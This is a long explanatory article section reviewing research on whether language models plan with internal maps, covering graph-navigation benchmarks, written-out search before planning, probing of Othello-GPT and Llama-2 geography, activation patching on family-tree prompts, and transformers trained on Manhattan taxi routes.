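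One story starts in a lobby with two doors. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest holds $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where a chest holds $50. The model must say which room to enter from the lobby to make the most money. In one follow-up question, the chest in room 5 now holds $100. In another, room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Human experiments on the successor representation used the same two kinds of change, to rewards and to links. Other questions open a shortcut or block a door, as in Tolman's experiments with rats.

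The researchers based these questions on six graphs. Three were a short line, a small tree and a longer line in which some moves had uncertain results. The other three had 15, 16 and 21 points in dense clusters, with few links between clusters. The points could represent numbered rooms, rooms in no particular order, people who knew one another, or objects. A model that had grasped the structure should do about equally well whatever the points represented.

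The paper lists eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 1, and its results include a ninth. The researchers collected 30 answers to each question at each randomness setting from the OpenAI models but only one from the others, so the scores for Claude and LLaMA are less precise. The table gives the average share of correct answers for four of the models.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | LLaMA-13B |
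|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step path | 99% | 76% | 57% | 23% |
| Two-step path | 82% | 73% | 61% | 22% |
| Three-step path | 55% | 37% | 27% | 4% |
| Changed reward | 67% | 57% | 48% | 28% |
| Changed links | 60% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| Shortcut | 56% | 52% | 62% | 11% |
| Detour | 55% | 51% | 50% | 19% |

GPT-4 could nearly always find the room next door, but it missed almost half of the three-step paths. Scores also depended heavily on the shape of the graph, not just its size. The models often did worse on the 15-point graph than on the 16-point one, which has more links between its clusters.

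Momennejad and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. In the small graphs, the story describes whole routes, so a model can often answer by changing one step of a route it has just read. In the clustered graphs, the text lists only single links, so the model has to assemble the route itself. When the goal was one cluster away, GPT-4 failed on all 30 attempts at the least random setting and succeeded on at most 10% of attempts at the others.

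### Three ways to get lost

A graph of six rooms can show what went wrong. Rooms 1, 2 and 3 all connect to one another, and so do rooms 4, 5 and 6. The only door between the two groups joins rooms 3 and 4. The task is to find the shortest path from room 1 to room 6.

| Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 → 3 → 4 → 6 | Correct, in three steps |
| 1 → 3 → 6 | Invented connection: no door joins rooms 3 and 6 |
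| 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 | Needlessly long: every door exists, but the path takes five steps |
| 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 → 2 → … | Loop: the path never leaves the first group |

The models made all three kinds of mistake on the clustered graphs, although they did well when asked to list which rooms were connected. They could also often recognise an invented connection as invalid when asked about it separately. So the models had the information such a map contains but had trouble using it.

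Breadth-first search reliably finds the shortest path by spreading outwards from the start. One step from room 1 reaches rooms 2 and 3. A second step reaches room 4, and a third reaches rooms 5 and 6. Tracing back from room 6 gives 4, then 3, then 1. Anyone who has to give the route immediately must choose between rooms 2 and 3 before doing any of this. Both are legal moves, and room 3 is better only because of a door further on. A language model that answers at once is in the same position, because it must finish the search inside its layers before it writes the first room.

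The researchers added a description of breadth-first search, or of a related method, to GPT-4's instructions. This helped with some questions, but it improved answers about paths to the next cluster only slightly, and only at one randomness setting. When GPT-4 was prompted to reason before answering, its score on ordinary shortcuts rose from 56% to 100%, but its score on shortcuts that involved teleporting stayed at about 50%.

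One heading in the paper reads "LLMs need a hippocampus and prefrontal cortex", though the text below it says only that practical applications may benefit from added memory and planning. The results don't support the heading's stronger claim, because the study didn't compare the models with people. The people in the original experiments learned each environment gradually and took the test only after showing signs of having learned it. Many people would probably struggle to find a path through 15 rooms from a written list of doors without a pencil. GPT-4's 30 failures show that it planned unreliably, but they don't show that it planned worse than people would.

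### What later models score

*Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) retested GPT-4 on CogEval's hard 15-room graph, adding a few worked examples that showed the intermediate steps. GPT-4's success rate rose from 20% to 47% on four-step paths. It rose from 54% to 91% on the task of reaching the larger of two rewards, where examples without the intermediate steps helped just as much. Since the model's weights hadn't changed, GPT-4 must have had more planning ability than CogEval had shown.

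Examples didn't always help. When one door closed and another opened, examples without intermediate steps lowered GPT-4's score from 54% to 38%, while examples that included the steps raised it to 69%. The examples came from before the change, so GPT-4 may have copied outdated routes. But there were only 13 problems, so the drop means GPT-4 solved two fewer.

Nobody appears to have published a full rerun of CogEval on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) used graph-navigation tasks from the same line of work to study how Microsoft's Phi-4 and its reasoning version reason. They grouped the models' activations during these tasks and matched the groups to operations such as picking the nearest neighbour. Adding a vector built from one of these groups to a model's activations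 made the matching operation appear more often in its written reasoning. The reasoning version combined such operations better than the original, which suggests that further training can improve planning without a new component.

The closest recent substitute for a rerun uses maps made of text symbols. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw a path from start to goal around obstacles, leave the rest of the map unchanged, and list the path's coordinates. They ran each model 100 times on each map.

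| Map | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 66% | 80% |
| Normal | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| Hard | 100% | 73% | 0% |
| Unknown cells, goal reachable without them | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Unknown cells blocking every route | 93% | 56% | 0% |

GPT-4o's paths on the harder maps often stopped partway. GPT-5, a reasoning model released in 2025, solved every fully specified map every time. That is a large change, but there were only three such maps, and solving one map 100 times is much weaker evidence than solving 100 different maps. Han and colleagues also didn't score path length, so GPT-5 may still have taken needlessly long paths. On the last map, some of its failures used diagonal moves, which the rules forbade. These moves were rare, but they are invented connections of a sort.

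Loops lasted longer in tests where the model had to discover the maze as it went. *MazeEval* (2025) reports that every failure in its mazes involved ten or more visits to the same cell. The models hardly ever walked into walls and had a complete record of their path, yet in larger mazes some turned back more than 60 times on average when the best route took 20 to 30 steps. *MazeEval* attributes the failures to a fundamental limitation of transformers, but a test of a few models can only show that those models explore badly, not that all transformers must.

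*Theory of Space* (2026) tested models that had to explore a space and form beliefs about where things were. Their beliefs about objects they had seen earlier got worse over time. But when the researchers supplied the correct map, the two models tested with it answered about 95% of the questions correctly. GPT-4 had the opposite problem in CogEval, where it failed to plan even though the text supplied all the links. By early 2026, models could apparently use a good map but still had trouble building one from their own exploration.

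*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) offers similar evidence. It used a probe to decode maps of a grid from an agent's activations. These maps were blurry, but on average the agent's move was the best one for its decoded map 82.5% of the time. Some moves that look like bad planning may therefore be sensible given an inaccurate map. However, the probe was complex enough that it could have added some structure to the maps itself.

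### Writing out the map before planning

If a model that answers immediately has to search within its layers, it might do better by writing out the search first. *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this on grids described in text. Each description gave the grid's size and the positions of the start, goal and obstacles, and each grid had only one valid route. The researchers trained models on 50,000 grids of up to 10 by 10 cells and tested them on 3,000 grids of up to 20 by 20.

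They compared models that learned to write different things before giving the plan:

- Some wrote nothing and went straight to the list of moves.
- Some wrote a conventional step-by-step explanation, which listed the positions along the correct route.
- Some wrote what Kim and colleagues call a cognitive map. Starting from one end, the model listed the possible moves from each position and where they led, until it reached the other end. It then traced the route back.

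In one version of the test, the model had to produce the whole correct route at once. In the other, it could move a little at a time, and after each move it learned its position and which directions were open. The ranges below cover variants that worked forwards from the start or backwards from the goal, with or without labels on dead ends.

| Text before the plan | Whole route correct | Reached the goal with feedback |
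|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 32.1% |
| Step-by-step route | 25.2–26.5% | 28.7–33.9% |
| Written-out map | 58.5–76.5% | 72.4–88.5% |

These averages include grids no larger than those in training, so the first two methods did even worse on the large grids than their averages in the table. Writing out the map didn't fully solve the problem either, because success kept falling as problems got harder. The map-writing models still succeeded more than 40% of the time on grids with a complexity score of 25, when the highest score in training had been 15.

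The step-by-step explanation probably helped so little because it contained no search. For the six rooms above, it would amount to "3, then 4, then 6", so a model has to find the route before it writes the first word. The written-out map would instead list rooms 2 and 3, then room 4, then rooms 5 and 6. Each line follows from the ones before it, and the model can choose the route at the end.

Prompting alone didn't produce these maps. Kim and colleagues showed up to four examples of the format to Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. None achieved meaningful results with it, but o1 reached up to 38% when the examples contained only the answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that o1's training may have taught it to try alternatives and correct its mistakes. If so, o1 had learned something like the search without the prescribed format, and the finding that models can't form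 such maps from a prompt may apply mainly to older, non-reasoning models.

This text is closer to a record of one search than to a cognitive map in Tolman's sense, which serves many goals. Kim and colleagues' model writes a new record for each grid and goal. Still, the method scales better than trial and error. With the written-out map, the number of moves grew roughly in proportion to the length of the best route. A model that they trained to explore and backtrack reached the goal more often, 94.5% of the time against 88.5%, but its number of moves grew with the square of that length.

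Kim and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why answering at once should fail. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token. They argue that finding paths on ever larger grids needs more steps than any fixed number of layers can provide. This gives the architectural claim only limited support, because the argument doesn't rule out success on a grid of fixed size, such as 20 by 20, and applies only to a model that has to answer without writing anything first. A model that writes out intermediate steps can do more computation as the problem grows, so its own text can supply the working space that the argument shows it needs.

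### Learning by wandering or from the best routes

Kim and colleagues described each grid by giving the coordinates of every obstacle. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025), Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues studied whether a network can work out a layout from journeys alone. They trained versions of GPT-2 small, an old design with 124 million weights, on a million four-by-four grids. Each place had a random two-letter name that changed from grid to grid, so memorising names did not help. The journeys were sequences such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", after which the next place must be "aa" again. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine solved the same kind of puzzle.

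The exploration-trained model learned to predict the next step in 120-step random walks. A route-trained model read a walk that visited all 16 places exactly once, then had to produce a shortest path between two of them. The researchers further trained a copy of the route-trained model on partial random walks of 10 to 50 steps, still requiring it to produce shortest paths.

On five-by-five grids, which were larger than any in its training, 98.3% of the exploration-trained model's next steps were valid. When a walk had visited every place, the model could always complete the trip back to the start. After only two or three steps of a walk, it scored 100% by favouring backtracking, which is always a legal move. Its accuracy fell to a low of 71% after about 11 steps. After 30 steps, the walk had covered enough of the grid for the model to exceed 96% without favouring backtracking. The dip probably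 occurred because the model was already backtracking less while its map was still incomplete.

The route-trained model solved every problem of the kind it had trained on but failed almost all others. It scored 0% when the introductory walk was a different length from those in training, and 3.6% on paths straight across a five-by-five grid. Training on random walks made it more flexible, and it scored above 97% with walks of 10 to 50 steps and 78% on the paths straight across. But it averaged only 42% on five-by-five grids and 17% on six-by-six grids, and it found 29% of the paths that were longer than any possible in its training grids.

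By the eighth of the exploration-trained model's twelve layers, a linear probe could recover each place's coordinates from the model's activations, accounting for 93% of the variation. The route-trained model's representations, by contrast, confused places that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid.

The researchers then tested whether the exploration-trained model could rely on its position information without the earlier directions. They let the network process a walk up to a chosen layer, set the activations of all the earlier direction words to zero, and let the remaining layers finish. They left the activations of the place names and the latest direction intact. On loops of four to twelve steps, the model failed almost completely when the researchers erased the directions in early layers, but succeeded every time when they did so at the eighth layer or later. By then the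 model must have stored the effect of the earlier directions elsewhere, presumably as positions attached to the place names.

For the route-trained models, accuracy recovered only gradually as the researchers moved the erasure to later layers. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these models never form a self-sufficient map and keep working out positions from the directions. They may be right, but the exploration-trained model had to complete loops in this test, while the others had to find shortest paths. The route-trained models may need the directions until later layers simply because their task is harder.

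The models also had different training targets as well as different journeys. The exploration-trained model learned to predict the walks themselves, while the others learned only from the answer at the end and could ignore anything in the walk that didn't help predict it. Transformers trained on Manhattan taxi journeys show a similar contrast between random walks and shortest paths, which makes it more likely that the choice of journeys matters too.

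The exploration-trained model had a good map, but nobody trained or tested it on finding a shortest path, so we don't know whether it can plan with that map. The route-trained models could plan, but mostly on familiar kinds of problem. All of these networks used the same architecture, so the differences came entirely from training.

### Training, working space or a missing component

On fully specified maps, the failures CogEval found have mostly disappeared. GPT-5 succeeded on maps where GPT-4o always failed, and Kim and colleagues more than doubled their models' success by changing only the text the models learned to write. Neither improvement involved a separate map or simulator. If the failures had come from a missing component, they should have persisted until engineers added it.

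It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from training and how much from working space. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in its data, its reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning it does before answering. Kim and colleagues' comparison is much better controlled, but a written-out map is longer than a list of moves. It therefore gives the network more computation as well as a more useful procedure. Training a model to write equally long text without any search would have separated the effect of the extra computation from that of the procedure.

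The best evidence for added structure comes from the rest of Mondal and colleagues' study, where a planner that made separate calls to GPT-4 to propose, check and compare moves solved 95% of the four-step problems. That supports the engineering claim for GPT-4, but every part of the planner was GPT-4 with different instructions. The model could already do each of these tasks and needed help combining them. Developers have since tried to train that skill directly into reasoning models.

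Exploration is the more promising place to look for a missing component. Models in *MazeEval* went in circles even though they had a full record of their path, and those in *Theory of Space* lost track of things they had already seen. The GPT-2 experiment suggests that training on exploratory data could help models explore, too. GPT-6.2's perfect score on the exploration games of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that such failures are probably not permanent, at least in small, predictable worlds.

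## Maps found inside trained language models

A model that passes a planning test might be using a map or many local tricks, so several groups have looked for maps inside trained networks. They have found a game board in a network trained on lists of moves, the rough positions of cities in Meta's Llama-2, and small family trees in models that had just read two sentences about a family. The board and the family trees are good evidence that the networks use maps, because editing them changes the networks' answers in predictable ways. The city positions are weaker evidence, because simple word statistics contain much of the same geography.

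### A board inside a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Every move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A game record lists only the squares played, such as E3, D3, C5, without the colours or flips. A disc may flip many times, so reconstructing the board from the record takes some work.

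Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on records of 20 million random legal Othello games. The network had one token for each playable square and was given no information about the board, the colours or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. Memorising games does not explain this result, since another version, trained without any game that opened on C5 (one of the four possible openings), still made an illegal top prediction only 0.02% of the time in games it had never seen.

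The researchers then trained probes to read each square from the network's activations as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. A more powerful non-linear probe got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer, against 26% for an untrained network. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, recalls being unimpressed by this result, because such a powerful probe might itself have worked out the board from a compressed record of the moves. The untrained network's much higher error rate makes that less likely, but training might have put the moves into a form that is easier for a probe to use.

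Neel Nanda and colleagues removed most of this doubt by changing the labels. Instead of black or white, they labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe could now read the board with 99.5% accuracy, according to Mitchell. The network had represented each disc relative to the player about to move, so the representation of a black disc switched every turn. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. A linear probe can't combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is in this way, because it can only add up evidence.

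*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that a decoder could get 80% of squares right by knowing which player had placed each disc and ignoring every flip. The linear black-or-white probe scored 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network tracked flips. The mine-or-yours probe scored 99%, against 81% for a decoder that ignored flips, so the network must have tracked them.

Editing the board in the network's activations shows that the network also uses it. Li and colleagues changed one square and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. They had to repeat the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers otherwise brought back information about the old board from earlier moves. In 1,000 ordinary positions, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 if the edit had had no effect. In another 1,000 positions that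 no legal game could reach, they contained 0.06 errors, against 2.59. The unreachable positions are the more convincing test because they can't have appeared in the training data, so the network must have computed the legal moves from the edited board.

### Many local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) examines how the network works out the state of the board. It concludes that the network probably combines many rules, each covering a small area. One rule is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 hold that player's discs. The rule sometimes gives the wrong answer, which later layers then correct.

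The researchers found similar rules for choosing legal moves. Across the board, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. For about 75% of these patterns, they found a neuron that fired almost exactly when that pattern, or another that allowed the same move, was present. But switching off such a neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average, so no single rule has much effect.

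This reply is a good objection to the idea that the network follows one neat algorithm, but a much weaker objection to the idea that it represents the board internally. Some local rules can fill in a shared board, and others can use that board to find legal moves. If the rules had gone straight from the list of moves to the next move, editing the internal board would not have changed the predictions so reliably.

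The network may have no better option than combining many approximate rules. A human player updates the board after each move, starting from the previous board. A reader commenting on Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that a transformer can't easily do this. The finished board for move 20 appears only in a late layer, too late for the layers that are working out the board for move 21. The network therefore has to assemble each board from the whole list of moves in only eight layers.

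Later work has mostly supported the finding about local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) used decision trees to describe neurons as rules. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that the neurons that apply the trapping rule are concentrated in two of the later layers. They also measured the total probability the network assigns to illegal moves, not just whether its top choice is legal. This total rose during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. A program that tracked the board exactly would have no reason to get worse, but approximate rules could easily fail in crowded late positions. Still, linear probes could detect from the activations whether a move was legal and, if it wasn't, which kind of rule it broke.

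The training games make a bigger difference. Li and colleagues trained another version on championship games, and 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal. Cao and colleagues report a later finding that this version does not treat the same board as the same state. It can predict a move after one sequence and reject it after another that leads to the same position. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones makes most of its games invalid. The difference may arise because expert games cover a narrower range of positions than random ones, much as shortest routes did in Baumgartner and colleagues' grids and in the internal map of Manhattan. The championship collection also held only about 140,000 games, so a shortage of data could also explain the difference.

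Mitchell adds that rules tied to particular squares can't easily adapt to a 10 by 10 board. This is a fair point, since a person who knows Othello could play on the larger board at once. Othello-GPT shows that next-token training can produce an internal representation of the board that the network uses, but not that the network has an understanding of the game that transfers to other boards.

### Cities and dates in Llama-2

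Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for something similar in a full-size language model. They gave Llama-2 the names of places and historical figures, one at a time, and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. They trained linear probes on the activations for some of the names, then used the probes to predict the coordinates or dates for the rest. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The probes reached 0.88 to 0.91 for the coordinates of places around the world, and 0.79 to 0.84 for the year a person died. Gurnee and Tegmark called such representations "the basic ingredients of a world model".

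Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with fixed word vectors, which are based only on the words that tend to appear near each word in a large body of text. Each name's vector was the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the name. On the same 39,585 places and 37,539 people, these averages predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57.

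The words around a place name evidently carry a lot of information about where the place is. The vectors for names of places further east were more similar to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". Vectors for names further west were more similar to those for words for American universities, and vectors for names further south to those for "dengue" and "mozambican". A probe can combine many such hints, even though none of these words gives a coordinate.

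Even the spelling of a place's name helps predict its location. Garg trained simple decoders on short runs of letters from the names and got an R² of 0.61 for places around the world. Names ending in "-ville" or "-grad", for example, are common in some regions and rare in others. Llama-2's probes did clearly better worldwide. Within New York City, however, spelling alone gave 0.33, and the published probes scored 0.22 for the smallest Llama-2 and 0.36 for the largest. Many of the city's place names contain a borough or a street number, so these scores are not evidence of a street-level map.

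### What Llama-2 adds to word statistics

Averaged word vectors can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, so Barenholtz also used a set that gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector. The table compares four sources on the places and people that have an article vector. The typical error is the median. Pythia-2.8B is an older and smaller language model than Llama-2-7B.

| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude / longitude | Typical error, places | R² for year of death | Typical error, years |
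|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

For year of death, the article vectors did about as well as Llama-2. For places, they matched Pythia's R², but their typical error was twice as large. The article vectors also have an unfair advantage, because the choice of article already settles which Paris is meant, while a language model has to infer that from the name.

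Llama-2's advantage over word vectors comes mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. This is enough for a very high R². A decoder that gave every place the average position of its country's places would assign Lyon and Marseille the same coordinates, but its R² would be 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2's. Within a country, Llama-2's predicted latitudes had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true ones, against 0.06 for GloVe. Within a century, none of the sources in the main comparison put people's deaths in order with a correlation above 0.12.

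However, the standard probe seems to understate what Llama-2 contains. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a country label could predict, then trained a new probe on what was left. The correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The original probe probably missed this finer geography because differences between countries account for nearly all the variation. When Barenholtz also removed whatever GloVe word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore holds some local geography that GloVe lacks, although richer word associations might still account for it.

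A harder test was to train a probe on four continents and predict locations on the fifth. For every source, including Llama-2-7B, the predictions were worse than guessing the average position of the left-out places. The probe should have worked on the fifth continent if latitude and longitude were encoded the same way everywhere. With whole periods of history left out, Llama-2 reached an R² of only 0.19 for year of death. These results are evidence against a single linear coordinate system for the whole world, at least in a model of this size.

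Decoding alone can't show that a network has a map. The researchers supply the coordinates when they train the probe, and the probe may compute locations from separate pieces of information that the network never combines. A map should also support inferences, such as which of two cities is closer to a third. A test equivalent to the Othello one would change Paris's location in the activations and check whether the model's answers about Paris's distance from Madrid and direction from Berlin change consistently. Barenholtz's criticism applies only to the probes, not to Gurnee and Tegmark's separate findings about individual neurons.

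### Geography from word counts

Psychologists had found geographic information in word statistics long before Llama-2. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan used latent semantic analysis, a method that gives words similar vectors if they occur in similar passages. From the vectors for city names, they recovered the cities' relative locations. They took this as a clue to how people form mental maps. Someone who has never been to Ohio may know that Cleveland and Columbus are fairly close partly because the two names often appear together.

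This makes Barenholtz's result harder to interpret than its title suggests. If people build some of their mental maps from word associations, a network's map isn't fake just because it came from the same source. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, classes these word spaces as similar to maps. Mitchell uses a ranking from Jacob Andreas of MIT that places a map above a look-up table but below an orrery, a mechanical model of the planets that can be used to answer questions about motion. Where the layout came from seems to matter less than whether the network can use it to work out things it was never told, and neither the word counts nor the probes test that.

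Scale may matter too. In 2021, Bastien Liétard and colleagues found that GPT-2 and two other small models predicted the coordinates of cities no better than static word vectors did. Llama-2, a larger model, clearly does better than such vectors. But the 2021 test covered only a few hundred cities.

### Alice, Beth and Carol

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) give the best evidence so far of map-like structure in full-size language models. They studied structure that a model builds while reading, rather than facts from its training, and tested it by editing activations.

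Each problem stated two relationships among three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." The model then had to answer a question about what the text implied, such as who Carol's grandmother is. The 14 settings also included ages, compass directions, company hierarchies and genes that activate or repress one another. The researchers tested 11 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 0.6 billion and 70 billion weights. The models received no worked examples and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Models with more than about ten billion weights answered reliably in most settings, and they did just as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

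To find out how the models stored the relationships, Qin and colleagues recombined activations from different prompts. They recorded a model's activations for every token at every layer as it read about one family and then another, and replaced part of the first record with part of the second. The model then had to answer questions from the mixture. Unlike a probe, this method uses the model itself to read the activations, so it can only detect information the model can use.

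The first experiment took the activations for "Beth" in the first sentence and replaced them with those for "Eve" from "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona." In the original prompt, Eve's mother was Daisy. The mixture should lead to different answers depending on how the model stores a family:

| How the model might store the family | Eve's mother | Eve's daughter | Alice's granddaughter |
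|---|---|---|---|
| As a tag on each name ("Eve: has mother Daisy") | Daisy | Unknown | Unknown |
| As the words in order | Alice | Unknown | Unknown |
| As two separate mother-daughter pairs | Alice | Unknown | Unknown |
| As three linked roles, each with a name attached | Alice | Carol | Carol |

The models' answers matched the last row. Eve's activations carried over her name but not her mother, and she took Beth's place in the whole family, including the link to Carol, even though the second sentence still said "Beth". When asked who Alice's daughter is, the largest Gemma model divided its probability between Beth and Eve, which makes sense if both names were now attached to the same role. Swapping the signals that mark where Alice and Beth stood in the text hardly affected the answers, so the roles aren't just positions in the sentence.

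### Names plus roles

The next experiment tested how a name attaches to a role. The simplest possibility is that the model adds two vectors:

activation ≈ name vector + role vector.

If so, researchers can isolate the difference between two roles by using the same name in both. They recorded the activations for Daisy as the grandmother in one prompt and as the granddaughter in another. Subtracting the first from the second cancels Daisy's name and leaves the granddaughter's role vector minus the grandmother's. They added this difference to Alice's activations and subtracted it from Carol's, without changing either name. The models then answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped places.

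This worked in most settings and models. The exceptions were in problems about order, such as who is taller or faster, where later words may have kept a copy of the original roles. The models separate roles from names much as the brain separates structure from content in the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, but that machine multiplies its two codes, while these models add them.

### Links or coordinates

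A model could store the two relationships as separate links and combine them only when a question requires it. Or it could combine them while reading and give each person a position, such as "two generations below Alice". The second method would work like path integration.

To tell these apart, Qin and colleagues used two prompts that differed only in the first relationship:

- Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.
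- Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.

Everyone in these problems is female, so Carol is Alice's granddaughter in the first prompt and her sister in the second. The researchers took the activations for the first prompt and replaced those from the second "has daughter" to "Carol" with the corresponding activations from the second prompt. If these activations contain only the link from Beth to Carol, nothing should change, because the link is the same in both prompts. If they contain Carol's position in the family, Carol should become Alice's sister.

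Carol usually remained the granddaughter, which is consistent with the models storing links. The models therefore seem to use something close to a labelled graph, the kind of knowledge that Warren and colleagues found in people who had learned an impossible maze.

Family trees also produced the clearest exceptions. When the researchers reversed the roles of the two prompts, some answers from the largest Gemma model matched the prompt that had supplied the transplanted part, as would be expected if that part carried Carol's position. Other answers from the same mixture fitted stored links. The 70-billion-weight Llama model showed a similar exception with the original arrangement. The models may store both links and positions and use one or the other depending on the question, but Qin and colleagues could not say what determines the choice.

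### A false memory that works in one direction

The last experiments examined how a model finds a role from a name and a name from a role. In attention, each earlier position has *keys*, which determine whether a later position retrieves information from it, and *values*, which contain that information. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model would have to find Beth's role, follow the link to her mother's role, and find the name attached to it. The keys must contain Beth's name for the first step, and the values must contain her mother's name for the last.

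Qin and colleagues tested this by averaging keys or values over many prompts with different names, which removes information about any particular name. The models could still answer when name information remained only in the keys of earlier layers and the values of later ones, but they failed with the opposite arrangement. In the largest Gemma model, keeping name information in only about 1% of the keys and values left performance nearly intact.

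The researchers then replaced the values that linked Alice's role to her name with the corresponding values for Daisy. The model still answered Beth when asked who Alice's daughter was, but it answered Daisy when asked who Beth's mother was. No family tree could make both answers correct. The researchers had predicted this inconsistency from their account of how the model finds names, which makes the account much more convincing.

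When the model has to supply a name, the edit works in only one direction. If the question already contains both names, as in "Is Beth's mother Daisy?", the model can compare their roles without retrieving a name from a role, and editing the keys changed the answers in both directions. Some edits also failed in the problems about order, probably because the models also stored the information elsewhere. The 1% of keys and values is therefore enough for the task but may not be necessary.

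### How far the family trees go

These maps are tiny, because each prompt contained only two statements about three people or things. A model that stores two links well might still make mistakes with two hundred. There was also only one path from Alice to Carol, so the tests included no loops, detours or choices between routes, which were Tolman's main reasons for proposing a map. The text stated every link outright, whereas an animal or a robot has to discover links by exploring.

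The models were also open-weight systems from 2024 and 2025, with at most 70 billion weights, and they could not reason in writing. Qin and colleagues suggest that writing could change the results, because every token a model writes adds new keys and values. A reasoning model might therefore rebuild its map as it works. Kim and colleagues' models did something like this when they wrote out the possible moves before planning a route.

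The result bears mainly on the functional claim. These models contain map-like structure, and they fail when researchers remove the parts that connect names to roles. The claim needs this kind of evidence, but the problems tested are far too simple to show that general intelligence depends on such structure.

Ordinary training on text produced a reusable map of relationships without an added component, and larger models of the same basic design used such a map more reliably. This also undermines a common reason for believing the architectural claim, namely that a network trained on text can't form one. The claim could still be true of larger or more changeable maps. The experiments do not test the engineering claim, because they include no model with an explicit graph to compare for cost or reliability.

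## A transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes

A street network has the loops and alternative routes that Qin and colleagues' family trees lacked. In 2024, researchers trained transformers to give directions around Manhattan, then drew the maps that those directions implied. The maps contained streets that could not exist, and the researchers concluded that none of the models had a coherent map. In September 2026, a second group looked inside the best of these models and found an accurate map. Most of the model's mistakes seem to have come from losing track of where the taxi was, not from a faulty map. The original conclusion holds up much better for the models trained on shortest routes.

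### Routes without street names

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses records of New York taxi rides. The records give only pickup and drop-off points, so the researchers generated the routes themselves. Their street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting a two-way street once in each direction.

Each training example consists of an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions such as "N NW E", and an end marker. It doesn't name the intersections along the way, so a model has to work out where the taxi is from the origin and the moves so far. The researchers built three training sets:

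- *Shortest paths*: 2.9 million routes, each the shortest between its two ends.
- *Noisy shortest paths*: 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers had added random delays to the streets, as traffic would.
- *Random walks*: 91 million routes in which the taxi turned at random. The destination was simply the place where the walk ended.

They trained a separate model on each set by ordinary next-token prediction. The shortest-path model has 89 million weights, and the other two have 1.5 billion each. None of them learned any language, so the study tests what a transformer can learn from sequences, not what a large language model has learned about cities. When asked for routes between pairs of places that had not appeared together in training, the models gave valid ones 96% to 99% of the time. The shortest-path model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

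### Why legal turns are weak evidence

One test is whether the next turn the model rates most likely is legal. A model can score almost perfectly on this test without encoding any information about its environment. A perfect model would need no further test, because Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that always accepts exactly the legal next turns also accepts exactly the legal routes.

Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Dropping a disc into any column with space is legal. Suppose the board is 1,000 rows high and a program always gives each column a probability of 1/7, regardless of earlier moves. Its choice is legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

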